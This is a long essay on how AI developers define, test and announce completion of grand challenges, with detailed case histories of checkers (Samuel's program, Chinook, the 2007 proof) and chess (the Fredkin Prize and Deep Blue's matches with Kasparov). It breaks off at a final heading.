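# How AI developers define and declare completion of their own grand challenges

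## What counts as completing a grand challenge

In artificial intelligence (AI), a grand challenge is a hard, publicly named task whose completion would show progress in the field as a whole. Examples include beating the world chess champion and driving a car with nobody at the wheel. The company or laboratory that takes up such a task very often also defines success, runs the test and announces the result. A completion claim is a developer's public statement that it has met a challenge.

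In October 2019 Google's AI company DeepMind said it had completed the challenge of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Its program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's online ranking, but had not beaten the best player in the world. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* carried DeepMind's statement and a reply from Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who said that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'". The two statements are compatible, because DeepMind was judging by rank, while Churchill was considering the level of a world champion and the program's weakness against unfamiliar strategies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers that tracks such milestones, took a position between the two and listed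 StarCraft among those "close to resolution".

The phrase "grand challenge" goes back in AI at least to *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), Raj Reddy's presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) defined the term as a difficult, goal-directed research effort "with distinct metrics". Some of the unfinished challenges he listed lack such metrics. Translation between any two of the hundred leading languages with less than 5% error has one, but "Encyclopedia on Demand" and "Remote Repair in Space" do not, so there is no way to tell when either is complete. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, a later review of the 1988 goals, found that researchers had quickly built the champion chess machine, a goal with a clear test in beating the reigning champion, and that self-replicating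 systems still needed breakthroughs.

### The six parts of a completion claim

A completion claim has six parts, and each can fail while the other five hold up.

| Part | What it settles | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The ability at issue, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein | The task needs less intelligence, or a different kind, than people supposed |
| Criterion | The result that counts as success, such as beating a champion or passing a score | A machine can meet it without mastering the task |
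| Conditions | The rules, interface, hardware, time limits and restrictions of the test | They favour the machine or leave out the hardest part of the task |
| Judge | Who decides whether the result meets the criterion: the developer, an outside body or a proof checker | The judge has a stake in the answer or sees only selected evidence |
| Declaration | What the developer says in public that it has achieved | The wording covers more than the test did |
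| Aftermath | What happens next: rematches, replications, newly found weaknesses | The developer retires the system before anyone else can examine it |

A high test score does not always show that a challenge has been completed. The challenges that Reddy listed as met in 2019 include understanding science textbooks, based on a system from the Allen Institute for AI that correctly answered 90.7% of the questions on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. The figure covers 119 multiple-choice questions from five years of the exam, none of them with a diagram. Programs that did little more than look for matching text had already scored 58.1%. For example, one question asked what may cause infections, and a search program could pick "microorganisms" because its stored text included a sentence about contaminated products causing infection. Modules that did some reasoning raised the score to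 72.2%, and large language models accounted for the rest of the gain. The final score is a good exam result, but the exam is a loose measure of understanding because a program can answer more than half the questions by looking up text.

The conditions of the contest have drawn the most argument, at least for games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven respects in which a contest between a person and a machine may be unequal: what each side perceives, how it acts, how much it has practised, what stored knowledge it can consult, how much computing power it has, whether nerves and fatigue affect it, and what it knows about the world outside the game. Contests between people usually regulate the first two and treat differences in the others as part of a player's skill. For example, a grandmaster earns praise for memorising more openings than an opponent,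 but the same advantage looks unfair in a computer. The paper concludes that only an artificial system practically equivalent to a human could compete on completely fair terms. If that is right, unfairness alone cannot invalidate a completion claim, since every contest between a person and a existing machine is somewhat unfair. It matters more whether the developer published the conditions, and whether the claim still holds once a reader knows them.

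Journalists overstate results too. Canaan and colleagues note that the IBM team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, kept speculation out of its paper on the system, while a magazine article headlined "Be Afraid" imagined machines with consciousness and free will. IBM weakened its own claim by what it did afterwards. Ensmenger (2011) reports in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, that IBM took the machine apart straight after a six-game match, which was too short to earn it a chess rating, and never disclosed its workings to researchers' satisfaction.

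Readers may learn little even from a claim that is sound in all six parts. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, distinguish milestone challenges, which pose one problem in one environment under fixed constraints, from benchmarks, which are sets of test cases that probe different abilities. They find the famous wins over professional players very impressive but hard to draw general conclusions from, because usually only one system can do the task, and running it costs too much for anyone to vary the set-up and see which component mattered.

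### Why researchers chose games

Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) that the field advances largely by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements, so that one could write its history as a geography of tasks. Many of those tasks are board games.

The rules explain some of this. Claude Shannon's *Programming a computer for playing chess*, published in 1950, points out that chess involves no chance once the players have settled who moves first, and that both sides can see everything that has happened, so every position is in principle a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon also liked that the legal moves and the goal were sharply defined, and that the game was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group at the University of Alberta solved checkers, said in Discover's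 *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that the rules of games are easy, "and they're fun."

But checkers, Go and Nim also have clear rules, and Ensmenger argues that chess owed its place to the institutions around it. Players recorded games in a standard notation, which gave researchers a large stock of machine-readable games. Tournaments had procedures for deciding winners and settling disputes. The United States had numerical ratings from the 1950s, first under the Harkness system and then the Elo system, so the public could follow a program's progress from year to year. Researchers working on language or deduction had nothing comparable to show, which mattered in the 1970s, when funders cut back on AI research after a critical British report.

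Chess also had prestige. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Newell and Simon attributed its favoured place to its Western reputation "as a pure contest of intellect". In 1958 they and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the line but dates it to 1973.) The Computer History Museum traces this outlook to a philosophical tradition that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence. Someone with a different idea of intelligence would have picked a different test.

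Prestige also made games useful in arguments about AI. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged a match between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus lost badly, and a professional bulletin reported the result gleefully. Ensmenger remarks that the defeat had no bearing on Dreyfus's wider critique, which did not depend on his skill at chess.

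Ensmenger's title comes from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 defended spending computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly used in much early genetics research. But a model organism also shapes the science that grows up around it. The chess programs that won tournaments relied on minimax search, which looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes the opponent's best reply at each step and chooses the line with the least bad outcome. Faster hardware made such programs stronger without new ideas, and by the end of the 1960s, on Ensmenger's account, competitors had all but given up other approaches. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies.

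### Who sets the challenge

The oldest grand challenges were set by outside sponsors. The British government offered rewards in 1714 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude, and the clockmaker John Harrison collected the last of several payments in 1773. The Ansari X Prize, announced in 1996, was for a private spacecraft that could carry three people and fly twice within two weeks. Reddy favours such prizes because they leave the method open and cost the sponsor nothing unless someone succeeds. Another advantage is that the sponsor defines success in advance and does not compete. In 2005, five driverless cars completed a course set by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and their builders did not have to argue that this counted as completing the challenge.

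A developer that sets its own challenge picks the task, the criterion and the time of the test, and need not mention failed attempts. This is an obvious weakness, but self-set challenges at least get tested. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists milestones from earlier surveys that language models could perhaps already meet in 2022, such as writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, but its authors knew of nobody who had checked. No developer had adopted those milestones as its own, and nobody had offered a prize for meeting them.

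In many cases, the developer sets some parts of the challenge and outsiders set others. New York State wrote the science exam, but the system's builders reported a score on the questions without diagrams. The StarCraft II ranking came from the game's online service, but DeepMind decided that Grandmaster was high enough. The question of who set a challenge therefore needs a separate answer for each part, especially the criterion and the judge.

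An outside sponsor can make the verdict on a grand challenge independent but still choose a criterion that measures the task poorly. The Fredkin Prize of 1980 set a clear criterion, offering $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. In Ensmenger's judgement, the prize sped up the narrowing of the field towards machines that could defeat people.

### Moving the goalposts

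AI researchers have long complained that critics raise the standard after every success. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes an "ever-moving goalpost": once a program solves a problem, people decide that the problem never required intelligence and classify the solution as "mere computer science". After checkers was solved, Roy Laird of the American Go Association told Discover that Go was "the last refuge of human intelligence". DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and attention moved to video games.

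Some people move the goalposts in bad faith, or at least because they have forgotten what they said before. But Shannon anticipated such shifts in 1950, writing that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter restricted the concept in 1996, a year before Deep Blue won its match, saying that a machine could bypass deep thought in chess as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. This was fair, because he did not deny that computers could win at chess, and he had changed his opinion about what winning shows on evidence that only a strong chess machine could provide. A critic who accepts the result but doubts its meaning is disputing the choice of task. The complaint about goalposts properly applies to someone who accepted a criterion beforehand and rejects it once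 a machine has met it.

Developers also change the criteria for completing a challenge, usually making them easier to meet and with less notice. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon held that a chess program was valuable only to the extent that it tried to simulate human thought, so playing good moves was not enough. The field dropped that requirement as search programs began to win, and by 1997 beating the champion was the only criterion. DeepMind stopped once its StarCraft II program reached a certain rank, although the precedent from chess and Go was to beat the best player alive. But DeepMind had also made the conditions harder during 2019. *AlphaStar* (2019), its October announcement, describes a restricted camera view and tighter limits on how fast the program could act.

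Whether a developer has lowered its criterion for completing a grand challenge depends on what it wrote down before the test. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* says that StarCraft had "emerged by consensus" as a grand challenge. Agreement on a task is easy to reach, but it doesn't settle what counts as completing the task, so whoever later claims completion can choose the criterion.

AI developers now also set capability thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models have reached them. These thresholds are part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A company that completes a grand challenge gains publicity, but one that finds its model over a threshold faces costs and delay, so it is tempted to set the threshold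 too high or report that the model has not reached it.

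## Checkers: from beating one player to a proof

People have called checkers "solved" based on three results: a single win over a capable player in 1962, a computer's world title in 1994, and a 2007 proof of how the game ends when neither side makes a mistake. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) called these publicly, practically and provably solving the game, respectively, though the proof had not yet been completed. The rules were the same throughout: each side starts with twelve pieces on an 8×8 board, pieces move diagonally, and a player who can capture must do so.

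### Arthur Samuel's one win

In the late 1940s, Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, planned to write a checkers program that would beat the world champion. His group could not afford the computer it wanted, and he hoped to use the publicity to raise money. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled expecting to write the program within months and beat the winner of a coming title match in a nearby town, and added, "How naive can one be?" After he joined IBM in 1949, the program became a way to study machine learning. It stored positions it had encountered and used experience to adjust the weight it gave to features of the board, such as how freely a player's pieces could move.

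In 1961 the editors of a collection of AI papers asked Samuel to write up the program's best game. He looked for a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, who lost to the program in 1962. IBM's Research News described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". But according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes at length from Jonathan Schaeffer's history of computer checkers, Nealey first won the Connecticut title in 1966, and his tournament results never justified his calling himself a master.

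Schaeffer later checked the game with his own, much stronger program. The position was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave Samuel's program a king for free. Nine moves later the program also blundered, with a move that Samuel praised in his notes as a master stroke, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a six-game rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. Schaeffer says the program then lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that Hellman won four games by mail and drew one hurried game, and said that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

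That was in 1967, yet the belief that computers had mastered checkers kept spreading. In 1979, Omni magazine wrote that "Computers became unbeatable in checkers several years ago." Samuel had never claimed this, and according to Schaeffer and Lake he apologised in a private letter for the trouble the misconception had caused. The misconception has persisted since his death. The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* still says the program beat "one of America's best players of the time", and a University of Texas at Austin course page, *Samuel's Checkers Program*, says it played at championship level in 1959.

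Schaeffer's list of exaggerations wrongly includes a 1965 forecast by the mathematician Richard Bellman that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. Bellman's full text, which Haworth (2020) reprinted with *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, shows that he was forecasting what his own mathematical method could do on bigger computers, not saying that Samuel had solved the game. His forecast was about three decades too early, but the idea of working through the game in layers, by the number of pieces left, was close to what eventually succeeded.

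Schaeffer and Lake probably overstate the effect of the Nealey game when they blame it for driving AI research from checkers to chess. Chess already had prestige, game records and a rating system, and Samuel himself had wanted to write a chess program until he learned that Claude Shannon was working on one. But the game did harm checkers research. In 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his request for money, and the reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

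### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer had written a leading chess program, but by the late 1980s IBM was about to put far greater resources into Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, he said he turned to checkers because he "naively thought" he could solve it. The game had too many positions for the computers of 1989, so he adopted Samuel's old target of beating the world champion.

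The champion was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor from Florida. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reported that he had lost seven games since 1948, two of them to Schaeffer's program, Chinook. The program typically looked at least nineteen moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and scored the resulting positions on 25 features its makers had worked out with a checkers expert. It also had a library of 60,000 opening positions and a database of exact results for endings with few pieces. Unlike with Samuel's program, most of its strength came from search and stored results.

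In 1990 Chinook came second to Tinsley at the US Open without losing a game, becoming the first program to earn the right to challenge for a human world championship. The American and English federations refused to sanction the match, saying the title was for humans. Tinsley, who wanted to play, resigned his title in protest, and the federations then created a separate Man-Machine World Championship. The developer chose the goal, but the program had to qualify through the sport's own tournament, and the governing bodies determined which title was at stake.

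Tinsley beat Chinook in London in 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. One of Chinook's losses was a forfeit after computer trouble. Another came near the end, when Schaeffer set the program to play aggressively because it was behind. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because of ill health. Doctors found pancreatic cancer, and he died in April 1995.

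Chinook held the title, but Schaeffer and Lake wrote that this was "obviously" not a satisfactory way to win it. The university's *Project Milestones* page attributes the victory to "human frailty". Over the two title matches, Chinook had won two games, lost four and drawn 39. It then defended the title against the grandmaster Don Lafferty, finished far ahead of the field at the 1996 US Championship, and lost only one of 242 games against the strongest players available. These results made it the best active player in the world, and Schaeffer and Lake said checkers could "in practice" be regarded as solved. But they could not show that Chinook was better than Tinsley, and nobody could arrange another match.

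In a 1990 game against Tinsley, Chinook made its tenth move and he immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook resigned on move 36. Several years later, with larger databases and a deeper search, the program could prove, without another game against Tinsley, that the tenth move had lost and a different one would have drawn. Schaeffer's team set out to do the same for the starting position, reasoning that if checkers was a draw, a program with perfect play could never lose to anyone. In the preface to the second edition of *One Jump Ahead*, his book about the project, Schaeffer links the proof to "the quest to prove computer superiority" over Tinsley.

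### What "solved" means

The team used definitions that the Dutch researcher Victor Allis had published in 1994.

| Degree | What is known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The result of perfect play from the starting position, but not necessarily how to achieve it | Hex, a first-player win with no known winning strategy on large boards |
| Weakly solved | That result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game | Connect Four |
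| Strongly solved | The result of perfect play, and how to achieve it, from every possible position | Tic-tac-toe |

The two higher degrees also require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise chess would count as solved, since a computer with unlimited time could search every line to the end.

On April 29, 2007, the University of Alberta team announced that "checkers is now solved". In Allis's terms, they had weakly solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. This criterion was much firmer than either of the earlier ones, because Allis, who was outside the project, had defined it thirteen years before, and Schaeffer and Lake had named weak solution as their goal in 1996. The team therefore could not have called checkers "solved" on the basis of a lesser result.

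### How the proof works

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team worked from both ends of the game and joined the results in the middle.

The backward part began with one piece on the board, where the side that has the piece wins. The program then worked out the value of every two-piece position from the positions that its moves lead to, and continued in the same way up to ten pieces. This produced exact results for 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The team built the databases for up to eight pieces between 1989 and 1996, then stopped for several years because the computers were too slow. In 2001, the team rebuilt those databases in a month.

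The forward part started from the opening and searched for lines of play that reached the databases. A managing program kept a tree of moves and replies and sent positions to other computers for evaluation, using about fifty on average in the last year. Chinook first estimated each position's result, usually in about fifteen seconds. If the estimate did not settle the position, a second program spent up to 100 seconds looking for a proof. The manager provisionally counted heavily lopsided positions as wins or losses so that it could outline the whole proof before working out the details. It then raised the standard for "lopsided" step by step until exact results had replaced all the estimates.

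A proof needs far fewer positions than the game contains. To show that Black can at least draw, the program needs to find only one good move for Black at each turn, but it must answer every possible reply by White. If each player has about *b* moves at every turn and a game lasts *d* half-moves, a full search covers about *b*^*d* positions, but a search that always tries the best move first covers only about *b*^(*d*/2), the square root of that number.

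This saving alone would not have been enough. The team calculated that, even on very generous assumptions, a search from the first move to the end of the game would have taken about 10^21 steps. A table of every position would have needed 5 × 10^20 entries. But forced captures clear the board quickly, and the search could stop whenever ten pieces remained, which cut off the long endings that made up most of the work. The finished tree held about 10^7 positions, and settling each one took a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, in addition to the work of building the databases.

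The team also had to decide which openings to prove. Counting the first three half-moves, checkers has about 300 openings, and it needed only 19:

- Black can begin by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies, and the program found a continuation for Black after each that at least draws. One of the replies also guarantees White a draw, so the value of this first move is exactly a draw.
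- Black has six other first moves, and the proof had to show that none of them wins. For this, one good reply by White is enough. In five cases White's reply forces Black to capture, so there was only one line to check.
- The sixth case took seven lines. A single forced line might have done the job, but human experts thought it was winning for Black, so the team picked a different reply for White and checked all seven of Black's continuations.

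For eleven of the openings, the team showed only that Black gets "at most a draw". They did not find out whether Black loses, because the answer would not change the value of the game. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reported that all 19 openings end in draws, but the team had proved this for only seven, and one of the others is a loss for Black.

### Who checked it

Schaeffer's group wrote the programs, ran them and did most of the checking. *Solving Checkers*, the 2005 report by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues on the first opening they solved, describes an error in this process. They thought the proof was complete in August 2004, but an inspection showed that the program had wrongly left out some positions in which one side was seven or more pieces ahead. The repair took until January 2005.

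The best outside evidence came from Ed Gilbert, who wrote a rival checkers program. By 2005 he had independently confirmed the nine-piece databases and 30% of the ten-piece ones. The team also compared its proof of the first opening with a standard human manual. The proof did not cover all 428 positions in the manual, but the team found no disagreement over any result. For the finished proof, the team argued that a stray error forty half-moves into the game would almost certainly not change the final result. That seems right for an isolated error, but a bug in the program that built the databases could have affected millions of positions at once, and Gilbert's separate computation protects much better against that.

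Anyone could consult the proof online, but a complete version would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the top of the tree and recomputed the rest on request, at about two minutes a search. A sceptic therefore had to rerun the software or write new software, whereas a machine-checked mathematical proof comes complete and a small separate program can verify it. Jaap van den Herik, a Dutch computer scientist who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain. Part of his reason was that Schaeffer had never published anything untrue. The claim has held up, and *Strongly solved Ostle*, a recent paper on another board game, lists checkers as weakly solved.

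### What the proof settles

The result of a match depends on who plays, how well they feel and whether the equipment works, and all three affected the 1992 and 1994 matches. The proof covers every possible opponent, so a program that follows it from the standard starting position could not have lost to Tinsley, however well he played.

The proof doesn't show that the program would have beaten him. Against a player who makes no losing mistake, it guarantees only a draw. If the opponent does make one, the stored tree may not contain the winning reply, because the team did not need it to prove a draw. In 1996, Schaeffer and Lake had already proposed a further degree, "ultra-strongly solved", for a program that also picks the moves most likely to lead a fallible opponent into error. Some reports missed the distinction. IEEE Spectrum told readers that even perfect play would leave them "absolutely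 no chance of winning", which is true only if the opponent is perfect too.

The proof is also of limited use to serious players. Tournaments draw the first three half-moves at random from a list of accepted openings because games from the normal starting position so often end in draws. The list had 174 openings in 2005, and most are not among the 19. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that players would love an "oracle" for every position, but that he had neither the patience nor the technology to build one.

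Murray Campbell, one of the creators of Deep Blue, praised the proof as a milestone but told Scientific American that the solver "can't 'explain' what it knows". It can report that a move draws but cannot give a reason that would help a person choose a move in another game. Schaeffer's team concluded that a program can reach perfection through deep search with very little knowledge of the game. That is a real finding about search, but it has little bearing on learning, which Samuel still considered the central problem of AI in 1983. His program learned from experience but never surpassed the masters. Chinook and the proof went far beyond them with almost no learning, so anyone who judged the field by its results at checkers would have concluded that learning hardly mattered.

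We may learn more about intelligence from the 2005 comparison with the human manual than from the proof. Over 75 years, players had analysed that opening along lines more than fifty half-moves long, and the computer found no mistake in their verdicts. Schaeffer and colleagues were more impressed by the depth of the analysis than by the agreement. The players had reached their verdicts by judging which few lines were worth studying, and the proof does not explain how they did this.

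## Chess: the terms of a champion match

Schaeffer's team set its own goal in checkers, but in chess an outsider put the goal in writing before any machine could come close to it. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, set up a series of prizes in 1980, and IBM's Deep Blue won the largest in 1997 for beating Garry Kasparov. IBM therefore could not choose an easier criterion, though it did control many of the match conditions.

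### The Fredkin Prize

The Chessprogramming wiki gives three tiers:

| Prize | Criterion | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | First machine to reach master level | Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories |
| $10,000 | First machine to reach international master level | Deep Thought, built by five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University |
| $100,000 | First machine to beat a world champion | Deep Blue, built by a team at IBM |

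The first tier left little room for dispute because the United States Chess Federation rated Belle by the same method as its human members. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the rating as 2250, and the federation's master class starts at 2200. The second tier is less clear. TIME described it as a prize for a grandmaster rating, a higher standard than international master. The difference probably mattered little, since Deep Thought had beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and shared first place in a California tournament with Tony Miles, a former British champion. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) also reports a tie for second place in a field of more than twenty masters.

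The exact wording mattered most for the top prize. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* described it as a reward for the first computer to beat a world champion. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) gave a more precise condition, that the program had to win "a regulation match". Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a single game under tournament conditions in February 1996, but it lost the match and won no prize.

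The criterion, set in 1980, did not provide for a split world title, which nobody could have foreseen then. Kasparov broke with FIDE, the international chess federation, in 1993, and by 1997 there were two world champions, with Anatoly Karpov holding FIDE's title. The prize-givers accepted Kasparov, who had the higher rating. Carnegie Mellon, which awarded the prize, also had ties to the winners. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who shared the money with Joseph Hoane, had worked on Deep Thought there. This connection hardly affects the result, because the score of the match was public.

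### Two matches on IBM's terms

IBM hired Hsu and Campbell in 1989, the year Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two fast games. He later played two six-game matches against Deep Blue.

| | Philadelphia, February 1996 | New York, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Kasparov won 4–2 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
| Positions examined per second | About 100 million | About 200 million |
| Prize money | $400,000 to the winner, $100,000 to the loser | $700,000 to the winner, $400,000 to the loser |
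| Changes to the machine | IBM could replace any hardware or software, even during a game | The same |
| Deep Blue's earlier games | The published rules gave Kasparov no right to see them | The same, though he had the six games from 1996 |
| Records of play | Operator to give the arbiter a printout within an hour of each game | IBM lodged logs with a neutral party, refused to release them, and published them later |
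| Next match | IBM got a rematch the following year | IBM refused a rematch |

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the checkers project, and the Dutch computer scientist Aske Plaat wrote an account of the second match, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. They thought the machine's biggest improvement was in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position when the program stops looking ahead. IBM had employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time since August 1996 to test and improve the program's chess knowledge, and other grandmasters played against it.

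IBM did most of its preparation in secret. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured the country playing exhibition games, but Kasparov had no recent games by the full machine to study. IBM's team could study games from his whole career, since publishers sold CDs containing hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games. Human champions also hide their preparation, but they usually have a public record of tournament play, and Deep Blue had almost none.

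The rules also allowed IBM to change the machine during the match. According to IBM's *Rules* page for the 1996 match, the company could replace any or all of the hardware and software "at any time during play", provided that nobody worked in the playing hall while Kasparov was thinking. The copy of the 1997 rules in Chandler Yergin's 2005 forum post *Re: A Blast from the past* has nearly the same clause. Both versions let IBM's operator offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the machine. According to the archived encyclopedia entry *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the developers said they used the time between games to fix weaknesses that had shown up in play. This was not plainly unfair, since Kasparov also had advisers and could change his approach between games, but it means that the winner was the machine together with the people who kept adjusting it.

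Two weeks after losing, Kasparov complained in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". He was wrong about the arbitrator, because the 1997 rules had the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, appoint an arbiter acceptable to both sides. Players could also take disputes to an appeals board that both sides had approved. McGill Reporter's *On the scene with Deep Blue II* names Monty Newborn, a McGill University computer scientist who had organised the 1996 match, as responsible for both the arbiter and the board. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but pointed out that IBM was paying all of them. They also noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov admitted in his article that he had accepted the conditions.

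Schaeffer and Plaat objected, more convincingly, that Deep Blue met the world champion because IBM offered him a great deal of money. A human challenger had to get past other leading players first, and Chinook had qualified to play Tinsley by coming second at the US Open. Deep Blue had shown that it could compete with Kasparov, but not that it could beat the other top grandmasters, whose styles might have been harder for it to play against.

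### The second game and the logs

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch comfortably. In the second, Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but instead played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no active play. He did not believe a computer would do this, and after the third game he publicly suggested that human players might have been choosing some of the moves. Campbell said he was livid, and Chung-Jen Tan, who led the team, denied that the machine had any human help during the games.

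Schaeffer and Plaat explained the move as computer chess programmers understood it. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on it instead of the usual three. It first rated the queen move highest, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material, so it lowered that move's rating. The bishop move kept the advantage without giving him that play.

Part of Kasparov's suspicion came from the end of the game. He resigned without seeing that he could have drawn by perpetual check, which means attacking the enemy king repeatedly so that it can never escape. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move had missed such a simple draw. But the program's search reached the consequences of the bishop move and stopped slightly short of the draw.

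The natural way to resolve this would have been to check the logs, which record the moves the program considered and how it scored them. Kasparov asked for them repeatedly. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the day the match ended, says IBM had agreed the day before to leave a copy with a neutral party, but would not release it to Kasparov or the public. Tan said parts might appear in scientific journals. In late May, Kasparov still did not have the complete printouts. IBM later put the logs on the internet.

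The 1996 rules required a printout for the arbiter after every game, although they did not specify whether it had to include the program's analysis. Yergin's copy of the 1997 rules has no such requirement, but the full contract may have had one. Nobody has produced evidence that IBM cheated, and the programmers' explanation accounts for both the brilliant move and the missed draw. Even so, IBM could have answered the accusation within a day. A log given to an arbiter straight after the game is also better evidence than one the accused company publishes later, when it has had time to alter it.

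### What six games can show

Suppose that two players are exactly equal, and that each game is a win, a draw or a loss with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for every head, and a six-game match is twelve tosses. The match ends level if exactly six of the twelve are heads. This happens in 924 of the 4,096 possible sequences, or about 23% of the time. The two players share the rest equally, so the chance that a particular one of them wins is

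(1 − 924/4096) / 2 ≈ 0.39.

In other words, a machine exactly as good as the champion, and no better, would win such a match about 39% of the time.

The Elo rating system, which chess federations use to rank players, makes it possible to repeat the calculation for unequal opponents. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

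*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With equal ratings *E* is 0.5, and with a 200-point advantage it is about 0.76. The formula does not divide the expected score into wins and draws. One simple way to divide it is to keep the two coin tosses per game but let each come up heads with probability *E*. The stronger player then wins with probability *E*² and draws with probability 2*E*(1 − *E*), which gives the original 0.25 and 0.5 when the players are equal.

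| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Stronger player wins the match | Match ends level | Weaker player wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 95% | 3% | 1% |

The same reasoning can be used to estimate the rating difference from the result. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, equivalent to seven heads in twelve coin tosses, which corresponds to a rating about 58 points above Kasparov's. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the score is consistent with a machine anywhere from about 170 points weaker than Kasparov to about 300 points stronger.

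The coin model is crude, though its draw rate happens to match the rematch, in which three of the six games were draws. More seriously, it treats the games as independent. Kasparov wrote that the second game "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. If so, the later results partly reflected the effect of that game. If game 2 had been a draw and the later results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue would not have won the prize.

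The last game lasted 19 moves. Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice in the opening, and his position collapsed. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had chosen the line deliberately because he expected that a computer would not give up a knight unless it calculated an immediate gain. By his account, the deciding game depended on a guess about a program he had had no chance to examine.

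Experts could also judge the quality of the moves, which is more informative than the score, but they disagreed. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. The Independent's chess column said that Deep Blue had not played well enough in the first five games to be a real threat to him. Christopher Chabris (1997), a former editor of American Chess Journal, called the machine "one of the greatest chess players of all time". Most experts had also read too much into Kasparov's strong finish in the first match, in 1996. They expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, but he scored two and a half.

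The terms of the Fredkin Prize made a lucky winner more likely because they rewarded the first program to win a match and did not count failed attempts against later ones. A program 100 points weaker than the champion has about a 10% chance of winning any one match, but about a 40% chance of winning at least one of five. IBM needed only two attempts and had clearly improved its machine between them, so this is not how it won. Still, meeting a criterion that requires only a first victory is weaker evidence of strength than people tend to assume.

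### No third match

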